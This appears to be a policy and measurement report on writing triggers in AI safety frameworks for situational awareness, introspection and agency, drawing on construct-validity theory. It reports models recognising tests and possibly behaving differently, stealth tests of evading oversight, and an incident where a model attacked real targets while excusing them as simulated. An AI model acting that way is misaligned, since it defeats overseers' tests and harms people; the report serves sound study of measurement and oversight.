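# Writing enforceable triggers for AI properties that cannot yet be measured

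## What a trigger consists of and why some properties resist one

In AI governance, a trigger is a condition in a commitment that, once met, obliges someone to act. Most published triggers concern what an AI model can do. For example, if a model can talk a novice through building a chemical weapon, its developer must make sure that customers cannot get that help from it. Developers publish such conditions in frontier safety frameworks, which pair capabilities with safeguards. They call the level of ability that requires action a capability threshold. Thresholds for weapons are hard to test, but those for introspection, situational awareness or agency are harder because researchers have no agreed test for these properties.

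Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a threshold of this harder kind, the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level. A model reaches it when its reasoning gives it "enough situational awareness" (the ability to discover and use details of the setting it runs in) and enough stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This definition and the rules around it contain the seven parts that every trigger has, even if its drafters did not write them all down.

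| Part | Question it settles | Google DeepMind's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Property | What must the system have? | Situational awareness and stealth |
| Indicator | Which observable results count as evidence? | "Early warning evaluations", with no particular test named in the threshold |
| Cut-off | How much of it? | "Enough" |
| Burden of proof | Which way does doubt count? | Towards action, if the company "cannot rule out" the harm |
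| Decider | Who says that the condition holds? | The company; an unnamed "appropriate governance function" then rules on the remaining risk |
| Required action | What follows? | Periodic risk assessments, and more safeguards if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
| Amendment rule | Who may change the text, and when? | The company, which reviews it at least once a year |

The strictness of the burden of proof depends on the level of confidence required, which nobody has written down. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop policies of this type, expects that testers will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability. Read literally, "cannot rule out" would therefore catch every capable model. Google DeepMind's own researchers have used a looser standard. Their paper *Evaluating frontier models for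 stealth and situational awareness* describes tests for both abilities and argues that a model that fails them "very likely" cannot scheme successfully, meaning that it cannot deceive its developer to pursue its own aim. Another company could require more or less confidence than that under the same wording.

When a model reaches the level, the company is obliged only to make an assessment, which is a weaker requirement than the word "trigger" suggests. It must add safeguards, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, only if it makes a further finding. The company may also accept the risk if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would lead to harm. So a model can meet the condition because nobody can rule out the ability, and still get no added safeguards because the company thinks the model is disinclined to use it.

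Google DeepMind has used the amendment rule freely. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts four editions of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* in 23 months. The first, of May 2024, dealt mainly with people misusing models. Google DeepMind (2025) added an approach to systems that deliberately undermine human control. The September 2025 edition still described the misalignment levels as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and gave no criteria for accepting the risk. The April 2026 edition supplied the criteria and placed the new misalignment level in a lower tier, for "significant" rather than "severe" harm, where the company need not write a safety case (a structured argument that a deployment is safe enough). The company used the level in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which includes an assessment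 against the lower tier under the heading "Loss of Control".

### If-then commitments

Google DeepMind's level is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition holds. In the Carnegie Endowment primer's version, the developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready.

A promise is easier to secure before the dangerous capability exists. People who expect the capability next year and people who doubt it will ever arrive can sign the same text, because the doubters expect to pay for little beyond the testing. Once the capable model exists, its developer has a product to sell and rivals close behind, so the same promise becomes expensive. With an early promise, a company's security staff also know what they must have ready. But Karnofsky warns against expecting voluntary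 commitments by themselves to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he allows for escape clauses that release a company when a less careful rival is "close to building more capable models". Such a clause is a second trigger, and its wording, "close to", is no more exact than "enough".

The evaluation nonprofit METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first company policy that September. OpenAI followed before the end of the year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to set thresholds at which risks would be "intolerable" and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 and says that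 a few jurisdictions have begun to turn the practice into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes thresholds and to comply with it. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to define risk tiers that are "measurable".

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements appear in twelve published policies. Most of these elements match a part of a trigger, though METR did not sort them that way.

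| Element | Policies (of 12) | Nearest part of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Property and cut-off |
| Full elicitation in testing | 7 | Indicator |
| Timing and frequency of testing | 9 | Indicator |
| Accountability | 12 | Decider |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Required action |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | Required action |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Required action |
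| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Required action |
| Rule for updating the policy | 12 | Amendment rule |

All twelve companies explain how they will revise their policies, but three of them (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) state no capability threshold. The rarest element is elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, which five companies do not commit to. Those five include Magic and xAI, the two companies that METR singles out for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. Relying on benchmarks without elicitation is a problem because a model that testers have not pushed can score below any threshold, however exact. METR has no category for the burden of proof.

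The count shows only that an element is present, not how good it is. It is also becoming outdated, because METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, and METR's *Published company policies* already lists version 3.1 of Anthropic's.

### Three properties that nobody can count

Introspection is a system's ability to report on its own internal states through a process that depends on those states. A model that writes "I am not sure" is introspecting only if uncertainty in its computation produced the words, not if it is repeating a phrase common in human writing.

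Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out facts about its circumstances and act on them. These facts include that it is an AI model, who is running it, and whether the current conversation is a test.

Agency is the capacity to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing actions and revising them as circumstances change, without a person directing each step. Stricter philosophical accounts also require the goal to be, in some sense, the system's own.

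Governments, by contrast, measure disasters in units they can count. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) reports that the United Kingdom's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. Officials may disagree about which deaths to attribute to a flood, but they know what counts as a death.

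Introspection, situational awareness and agency are latent, meaning that nobody observes them directly. Testers infer them from indicators such as test scores, and the same score can have more than one cause. Measurement theorists call such properties constructs. All three also come in degrees. A chatbot that knows it is a chatbot has some situational awareness, and a program that retries a failed step has, on a generous reading, some agency. A drafter must therefore choose a threshold on a continuum that has no natural cutoffs or units.

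Theorists also disagree about what the properties are, which is a bigger problem than imprecision. People who disagree about what introspection is will disagree about which experiment would reveal it, and more results from either side's experiment may not settle the dispute. Agency has the plainest outward signs, but even there the Frontier Model Forum writes that risks from autonomous behaviour are novel and "lack established assessment frameworks". It contrasts them with weapons and cyber attacks, which have historical precedents.

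The last difficulty, which casualty figures don't have, is that the property can alter the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, Mythos Preview, which the company has since superseded, privately considered that it might be under test. It did so most in scenarios such as resisting shutdown. This makes a situational-awareness trigger nearly circular, because the more situational awareness a model has, the less a low score proves that it lacks it. The problem also affects other triggers, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon report has a separate heading for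 "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Triggers are harder to write for some properties than for others. Agency shows in behavior, since a model either finishes a long task or fails to, and the disagreement is mostly about where to set the threshold. Introspection is harder to test because a good imitation could produce almost all of the same outward signs.

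### Vague wording, exact wording

A drafter who faces such a property has two obvious options. One is to describe it in general terms and leave the application to judgement. Microsoft does so openly, preferring qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the science is young. This is a fair argument, since a number chosen today may look wrong in a year. But it leaves the flexibility with the developer that the commitment is supposed to bind. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines conditions that someone might have written in 2020 as grounds for a pause, including that AI "exhibits some degree of agentic capabilities". The post argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them and that companies should therefore pause. Yet a developer bound by the condition on agentic capabilities could have answered in any year since 2020 that its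 models did not yet have them to a sufficient degree, and nothing in the text would have proved it wrong. Legislators also use general terms. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* points out that "loss of control" appears in Senate Bill 53, in the European code and in company policies, although policymakers lack an "actionable, shared understanding" of the phrase.

The other option is to name a test and a score. The Carnegie Endowment primer shows the drawback of this, in a case easier than any of the three properties. For a trigger about help with weapons, the ideal experiment would give determined novices some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Testers could instead set laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute, but these are still slow and expensive.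 Most evaluations in 2024 were cheaper still and consisted of questions about chemistry and biology, which are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to make a good adviser to a weapon-builder, but one that does well may or may not. Each simpler test is easier to run and its result is easier to check, but it is less like the task the trigger is meant to cover.

For the weapons case, we can at least describe an ideal experiment. An ideal test of situational awareness would have to be indistinguishable from deployment, even to a model skilled at telling the two apart. For introspection, it is unclear what observable event would count as success.

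Drafters who choose between the two kinds of wording are trading off three easily confused aims. A trigger is checkable if an outsider can tell whether the condition holds, enforceable if someone can compel the action, and valid if the condition tracks what matters. Google DeepMind's level is largely valid because it explicitly names the feared outcome, the undermining of human control. But it is hardly checkable, because no outsider can settle what "enough" means. A fixed score on a public benchmark would be easy to check but much less valid. A trigger set at 1,000 deaths would be checkable, and valid as a measure of harm, but it would be met only after the harm it was meant to prevent, which is why developers write triggers about capabilities.

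Enforcing a trigger usually depends on being able to check its condition, because a court or regulator has trouble compelling an action when it cannot establish that the condition has been met. Drafters can reduce this dependence by naming a person or body whose declaration settles the question. Anyone can then check whether the declaration exists, even if nobody can verify the judgement behind it. The trigger then depends on who makes the declaration and who appointed them.

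Legal backing also leaves open the choice between vague and precise wording. Senate Bill 53 requires a developer to comply with its own published framework, which gives the developer a new reason to write "enough" where it might otherwise have committed to a number. The European code's requirement for "measurable" tiers encourages precision, but a signatory could meet it with a precise score on a test that has little to do with the risk.

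## How measurement theory makes a vague property testable

A drafter who writes "enough situational awareness" names a property but leaves other people to decide how to recognise it. Psychologists and political scientists have long had the same problem with anxiety, intelligence and democracy. Since the 1950s they have developed procedures for turning such a word into a score and checking whether the score means what its users claim. These procedures require people to state the claims that a score depends on, so that others can test them, but do not settle what the property really is.

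### From word to score

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide the route from concept to score into four levels. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a word. The systematized concept is the explicit definition that particular researchers adopt. Indicators are the procedures those researchers use to score cases, and scores are the results. Adcock and Collier mostly use democracy as their example. The right-hand column below applies their levels to situational awareness, with an invented score.

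| Level | Democracy | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Anything from free elections to social equality | Anything from knowing that one is an AI model to recognising a test |
| Systematized concept | Free elections that produce a government with real power to rule | The ability to discover and use details of the setting a model runs in |
| Indicators | A ten-point scale with rules for rating countries | A set of tasks with rules for marking them |
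| Scores | Mexico before 2000: 5 out of 10 | Model M: 4 tasks out of 10 |

Most trigger wording stops at one of the top two levels. "Loss of control" in California's Senate Bill 53 is a background concept, and so is "some degree of agentic capabilities". Google DeepMind goes one step further by defining situational awareness, but its trigger uses the word "enough" in place of indicators and scores. A trigger that consists only of a benchmark score starts at the third level and omits the definition, so a critic who thinks the benchmark is a poor one has no definition in the text to judge it against.

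The levels also separate two complaints that people often confuse. Someone who objects to Mexico's 5 may think that the scale fails to capture the chosen definition, or that the definition itself is wrong. Adcock and Collier treat only the first complaint as a question of measurement. For example, the economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy by its procedures. Critics who wanted the definition to include social and economic outcomes had a serious argument, but better ratings of elections could not have settled it. This separation helps a drafter, because philosophers who disagree about the nature of introspection can still agree on whether a test captures the definition in a particular commitment. But a narrow definition may leave out what people feared.

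Definitions also change as results come in. Scholars of Latin America found that some governments with fairly free elections could not govern, because the army kept control of whole areas of policy. These countries counted as democracies under procedural definitions, so scholars added the condition that elected governments must have effective power. Adcock and Collier call this a friendly amendment, since it brings the definition closer to the original idea. A company that revises a trigger after its model has met it may also call the change a friendly amendment, and readers will not always be able to tell from the wording alone whether that is fair.

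### Evidence that a test measures the property

Researchers cannot check an anxiety test against anxiety itself, so Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed checking it against a theory. On their account, a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from the system of laws in which it occurs, which they call a nomological network. Some of those laws must lead to things that people can observe. To validate a test, researchers derive predictions from the network and check whether the scores match them.

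They illustrate this with an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone else could argue that it measures academic ambition instead. More findings help to choose between these explanations. X correlates .45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and patients diagnosed with anxiety score higher than three other groups. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition.

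A drafter could build a small network for situational awareness in the same way. If a test measures situational awareness, a model's score should fall when testers remove clues about where the model is running, but stay about the same when they change only the subject of the questions. High scorers should also do better at other tasks that depend on such clues. Any of these predictions could fail, so confirming them would be evidence that the test measures situational awareness.

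A failed prediction does not show which of Cronbach and Meehl's three possible explanations is right: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. A researcher may assume any of these and continue working. Practical use has a stricter rule. There, they write, "the burden of proof is on the test", and nobody should base a final decision on it until the evidence supports it. They also require new data whenever a researcher changes the theory to fit an unexpected result. For a trigger, that would mean that a developer who redefines the property after a surprising score cannot cite the same score as support for the new definition.

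They argue that public validation is impossible unless the users of a construct accept substantially the same network, a condition that is hard to meet for a property as disputed as introspection. The parties to a commitment can get round this by writing a small network into its text and accepting that network only for the purposes of the commitment.

Validity in this tradition is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a test of creativity correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two tests have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound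 on the relevant share. The true share would lie somewhere between 36 and 84 per cent. Even a range this wide is more informative than a claim that the test "is valid".

AI researchers are borrowing this method from psychology, where researchers often praise it but mostly don't use it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that the term construct validity is everywhere but few researchers test it with a network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

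### Several properties, several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this programme into a readable table. They observe that a score always reflects both the property and the method used to test it. A written quiz on honesty, for example, partly measures honesty and partly measures how people answer quizzes. To separate the effect of the property from that of the method, researchers need to test at least two properties with at least two methods.

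Suppose testers test thirty models for situational awareness and general knowledge, using a multiple-choice quiz and a practical computer task for each property. The numbers below are invented. Those in brackets show how closely each test's results agree when the testers repeat it.

| | Awareness, quiz | Knowledge, quiz | Awareness, task | Knowledge, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, quiz | (.90) | | | |
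| Knowledge, quiz | .80 | (.92) | | |
| Awareness, task | .35 | .30 | (.85) | |
| Knowledge, task | .32 | .55 | .60 | (.88) |

The two awareness tests correlate at .35. This is clearly above zero, which is some evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different methods of measuring the same property agree. It is also slightly higher than .30 and .32, the correlations between tests that share neither property nor method. But the awareness quiz correlates far more strongly with the knowledge quiz (.80) than with the other awareness test, and the two quizzes agree nearly as well as two sittings of the same quiz. The awareness quiz therefore has poor discriminant validity, meaning that it does not separate its property from others. A developer who used it in a trigger would mostly be measuring how well models do on quizzes. If the correlation had been .80 between the two awareness tests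 and .35 between the two quizzes, the awareness quiz would have passed all of these comparisons. Campbell and Fiske also check that the properties relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used, which requires at least three properties.

Real tests fail surprisingly often. Campbell and Fiske re-examined a study of a "social intelligence" test from the 1930s, treating three parts of the test as three methods of measuring that trait. The parts correlated only .30, .23 and .31 with one another, less than they correlated with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. In an experiment on animals' drives, hunger and thirst correlated .87 when researchers measured both with an activity wheel, about as closely as each measure correlated with itself on a retest. The scores evidently depended more on the wheel than on the difference between hunger and thirst.

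Applying the table to AI raises two problems. A larger or newer model tends to be better at almost everything, so scores will correlate highly across models even when the tests measure different properties. Models from one company also share data and training methods, so thirty models give less evidence than thirty unrelated people would. A drafter can still ask for the table, but should expect convergence to be easy to show and discrimination to be hard.

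### From a score to an obligation

People use psychological tests to decide who gets a job or a place on a course, and Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) counts these effects as part of validity. Messick argues that both the interpretation of a score and the action people take on it need to be valid. A test can go wrong in two main ways. It can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or it can pick up things unrelated to the construct, which make it too hard for some test-takers (a science exam in difficult prose) or too easy for others (a reading passage they already know). An AI model that misreads the instructions will score too low on any property, and one that was trained on the questions will score too high.

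On this view, harmful consequences make a test invalid only when they come from one of those faults. If a trigger delays a useful product because the model really has the dangerous property, the delay is a drawback of the policy, and people can argue about whether it is justified. If the delay comes from a badly worded question, the measurement is at fault. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that Messick's approach uses "validity" for two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a given use of it is justified. Separating them is more practical for someone writing a trigger, because a company might accept that a test measures agency and still deny that a score of 70 calls for a halt. The trigger's text should make it possible to tell which of these the company is disputing.

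Michael Kane's approach separates the two questions but addresses both in one argument. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) asks researchers to write out the reasoning that leads from a score to a conclusion or decision, then collect evidence for its most doubtful steps. He warns that without such a plan, they will collect the easiest evidence to get and treat it as a complete answer. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) distinguishes four kinds of step, which for a trigger on situational awareness might run as follows.

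1. Scoring: the markers turned the model's transcripts into a number correctly.
2. Generalization: the model would have got a similar number on other tasks of the same type.
3. Extrapolation: performance on such tasks reflects what the model can do in ordinary use.
4. Decision: a model that can do this much calls for the required action.

A chain like this is only as strong as its weakest step. Most of the effort in AI testing goes into the scoring and the number of tasks, but for the properties in this report the weakest step is usually the extrapolation, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Running more tasks of the same kind does not make the extrapolation more reliable.

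The chain also exposes assumptions about how scores are combined. Kane's example was a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus, and Messick points out that an ordinary total score lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Google DeepMind's level requires both stealth and situational awareness. If testers added the two scores, a model with high awareness and no stealth could reach the cut-off without fitting the definition. Separate cut-offs for stealth and awareness would match the text better.

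### Measuring something that may not exist

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They reject the view, assumed so far in this section, that validity is a matter of how good the evidence is. On their account, correlations with other measures are irrelevant to validity, and researchers should study how the attribute affects the answers.

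The argument is strongest when the attribute might not exist. *The end of construct validity* uses the example of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then measurements of phlogiston were valid while chemists accepted the theory and became invalid when they refuted it. The article calls such consequences absurd and treats validity as a property of the instrument. On that view, the phlogiston measurements never measured phlogiston, however well they agreed with one another.

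I find this convincing as an account of what "valid" ought to mean, but no one can enforce it directly. A developer cannot wait for proof that introspection exists in machines before deciding what to do about a test result. The developer can, however, show how strong the case is today, which is the standard of Cronbach and Meehl and of Kane. Borsboom and colleagues improve that standard by asking for evidence about causes. AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists in gathering this evidence, because they can alter the inside of a model and see whether the score changes.

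The problem is harder when there is no settled theory of the property. Early thermometer makers faced this difficulty. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed a thermometer they already trusted. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how they made progress. People started from the sense of touch, built instruments that roughly agreed with it, and then used those instruments to correct touch and build better ones. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer using as little theory as possible. He checked whether instruments of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even with air of different densities, so he preferred air thermometers. Chang calls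 this gradual self-correction epistemic iteration.

Cronbach and Meehl had used the thermometer to make a similar point. People accepted mercury thermometers because observers agreed on the readings and because the readings revealed regularities, such as nearly constant melting points, that people had not detected by touch. The kinetic theory of heat later explained why the thermometers worked. Cronbach and Meehl saw a parallel in the Binet intelligence scale, which people first valued because it agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists would look for what had misled the teachers.

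This approach carries over better to agency than to introspection. Thermometer makers could start from the undisputed fact that boiling water is hotter than ice. They could also heat and cool things at will, and the water could not change its behavior because it was being tested. Agency has a similar starting point, since people would broadly agree that a program that plans and finishes a week's work has more of it than a spelling checker. Better tests could refine that ordering. Situational awareness has clear cases too, but a model that has it can recognize a test and behave differently. Machine introspection has no agreed pair of cases, one with the property and one without, to start from. Researchers can try to create such a pair by changing a model's internal state, but whether the resulting reports amount to introspection is part of the dispute.

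Intelligence testing is a warning that agreement between instruments can make a measure stable long before anyone knows what it measures. Test scores replaced teachers' judgments of intelligence, but no universally accepted theory explains the scores as kinetic theory explains temperature, and people still argue about what the scores measure. A stable measure may be enough for a trigger, provided that the obligation depends on what a high score predicts and would still stand if people stopped using the property's name for the measure.

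### Safety frameworks and benchmarks as instruments

In 2021 the computer scientists Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied these ideas to algorithmic fairness, calling the approach measurement modeling. A measurement model is a statistical model that connects a construct with its indicators. For instance, a court's software infers a construct, the risk that a defendant will reoffend, from observed indicators such as criminal history. People judge the model by its validity and its reliability (the consistency of its results).

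*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies the idea to version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, a 2023 version the company has since replaced. On this reading, the construct is catastrophic risk. The indicators are the model's capabilities, its results on particular tasks, the setting where people will use it, and the findings of red teams (testers who try to make a model misbehave). The output is an AI Safety Level, which ranks models but doesn't measure how far apart the ranks are.

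Kasirzadeh finds six faults in the policy, half of them in its definitions. The policy counted only devastation "directly caused by an AI model", which left out harm from several models acting together and harm through a long chain of causes, such as an arms race. It also left its upper levels undefined. It gave no rigorous justification for the figures in its definition of a catastrophe, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a developer who could change these figures could put a model in a lower class. Red-teaming is a weak indicator because it depends on the testers' skill, and a clean result doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. Finally, the policy didn't hold developers responsible for classifying a model too low. Kasirzadeh suggests addressing this with financial obligations tied to the accuracy of the classification and outside panels to refine the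 criteria.

I think the complaint about the undefined upper levels is the weakest of these, because the lower levels can still bind. The first two faults are more serious, and better testing would not fix them. A test of one model cannot detect a risk that several models create together. Both faults also show the problem with choosing risk as the construct. Risk depends on users, safeguards and rivals as well as on the model, so tests of the model can cover only part of it. The indicators for a capability trigger have less to cover.

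Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, have the same weaknesses on a larger scale. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to see how benchmark builders deal with construct validity. It warns that weak links between tasks and the phenomena they are supposed to measure lead to poorly supported claims and to policy without solid evidence. It also provides a checklist for builders. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's two kinds of validity to examine 56 benchmarks.

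*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) shows how one might put numbers on the problem. There are many benchmarks for mathematical reasoning, and if they measure the same thing, models' scores on them should converge. The simplest way to express this is a latent factor model, which in its basic form is

score on test *i* = λᵢ × ability + errorᵢ

where λᵢ, the loading, says how strongly the test reflects the ability. If everything is on a standard scale and the errors are unrelated to the ability and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of .8 and .7 should correlate .56. A much higher figure suggests that the tests share something else, such as a format or leaked questions, as the two quizzes in the invented table did. A good fit does not show that a single ability exists, however, because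 the same correlations can arise when several skills help one another along. Borsboom's objection applies to the equation as much as to the older methods.

### Questions about an indicator

Before putting an indicator into a trigger, its drafter should be able to answer these questions in writing:

- Which definition does the indicator serve, and is that definition in the text of the trigger?
- Which parts of the definition does the indicator leave untested?
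- What else could produce a high score, and what else could produce a low one?
- Which results did its supporters predict in advance, and which result would have made them give it up?
- Does it agree more closely with a different kind of test of the same property than with tests of other properties in the same format?
- Does the score change when experimenters alter the property itself and hold the rest of the system fixed?
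- On which models did researchers check all this, and how do those differ from the models that the trigger will cover?
- What is the evidence for each step from the score to behaviour in ordinary use, and from that behaviour to the required action?
- If researchers later conclude that the property does not exist, or that it is really two properties, what must the developer still do?

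## Situational awareness as a trigger

Drafters should know which definition of a property an indicator is meant to track before they put the indicator in a trigger. This is hard for situational awareness because the term covers at least four abilities: knowing that one is an AI model, knowing the facts of one's deployment, recognising tests, and using any of this knowledge when choosing what to do. Models acquire these abilities at different times, so a trigger that names only "situational awareness" does not make clear when it takes effect.

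### Four abilities that arrive at different times

| Ability | Possible condition | When a model would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that it is a model | It identifies itself as an AI system from context | Practically any current chatbot already does |
| Knowing its deployment | It works out its own limits, tools and permissions | Some models did so in part by late 2025 |
| Recognising tests | It tells tests from real use better than a stated rate | Already or not yet, depending on the rate |
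| Using the knowledge | It changes a consequential choice because of what it knows | Already in some tests, but not reliably |

A trigger based on the first ability would apply to every developer immediately and permanently, so it could not help anyone decide when to act. A single model can have some of the other three abilities and lack the rest. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) quotes reasoning in which the model showed that it knew it was a language model in an artificial environment. In an easier version of one task, it wrote that the instructions were "likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment". But it solved only 3 of the report's 11 situational-awareness challenges, and Google concluded that it had not reached the company's threshold.

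The abilities that make up situational awareness also do not come in a fixed order, with each one implying the ones before it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then studied the model in simulated copies of the exercise and found that it frequently gave invalid justifications for believing its targets were part of the simulation. The model correctly recognised that it was in a test but misjudged what the test included.

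The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A trigger based only on high situational awareness would miss this case, because the model either acted on a false belief about the setting or made an excuse for something it was going to do anyway.

### What researchers have measured

The Situational Awareness Dataset (2024), an early instrument, covered seven components. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes one of them, STAGES, in which models classify short text excerpts as coming from evaluation or deployment. A total score across all seven would not show how well a model recognises tests.

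Google DeepMind's 2025 evaluations require the model to act on what it knows. In the situational-awareness challenges, the model works as an agent and often has to notice that it can change its own circumstances. In "Max Tokens", for example, a settings file severely limits how much the agent can write at a time, and the task needs a longer answer. The agent can succeed only if it notices the limit and changes the file. The stealth challenges give the model a hidden objective that it must reach without raising suspicion. In one, it handles customer-support tickets under rules that slow it down, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them.

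Google tested a version close to the final Gemini 3 Pro, running 50 attempts per model. That version solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges (the report gives the stealth total as five in one place). Compared with the Gemini 2.5 models, it did notably better on two situational-awareness challenges and much worse on one stealth challenge.

These challenges test knowledge and its use together, so a model that notices a limit but doesn't act on it gets the same failing result as one that never noticed. For example, Gemini 3 Pro noticed that a faulty calculator gave strange results, but reasoned that in "these environments" one usually sticks to the tool because a later check might depend on it. A model that reasons this way could fail a situational-awareness challenge because it recognised the setting as artificial.

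Other researchers have concentrated on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. An earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, which *EvalDetectBench* summarises, found values of up to 0.83 across nine frontier models and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *EvalDetectBench*, from September 2026, used 12 models as judges of 13 benchmarks and found values above 0.75. It prompted the models but did not train them for the task, to avoid overestimating the ability. The two sets of figures come from different transcripts, so they do not show a trend.

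*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the most recent numbers for Anthropic's current models, which come from the company's automated behavioural audits and appear in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

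### Speech, classification and internal state

A developer could look for evaluation awareness in what the model writes, in how well it tells tests from real use, or in its internal state. These indicators often give different results, so a trigger must specify which one it uses.

A model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* notes that models that do not write out their reasoning mention a test in under 1 per cent of cases, yet do not obviously behave as though they were unaware. It therefore treats stated suspicion as a lower bound on awareness and asks the models directly. Stated suspicion can also overstate awareness, because a model that suspects everything will be right about every test. To measure whether a model can tell tests from real use, researchers also need its rate of suspicion in real use.

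Suppose a model flags 90 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real jobs as tests (the numbers are invented). In a test suite, it would seem to recognise tests reliably. But if only one job in a thousand is a test, among 100,000 jobs it correctly flags 90 tests and wrongly flags 9,990 real jobs, so more than 99 per cent of its flags are false. A developer that published only the 90 per cent figure would not reveal this. The false alarms also matter in themselves, because the Mythos 5 incident shows what can happen when a model treats real people as simulated.

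Internal evidence has a different weakness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, on the internal activity of six open-weight models. At the best layer, the probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. The information is therefore present inside the model, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned a difference in format between the two kinds of prompt, which would be the poor discriminant validity that Campbell and Fiske warned of. For these reasons, the study measures separately whether a model represents the distinction, whether its output mentions it, and whether the representation affects the output.

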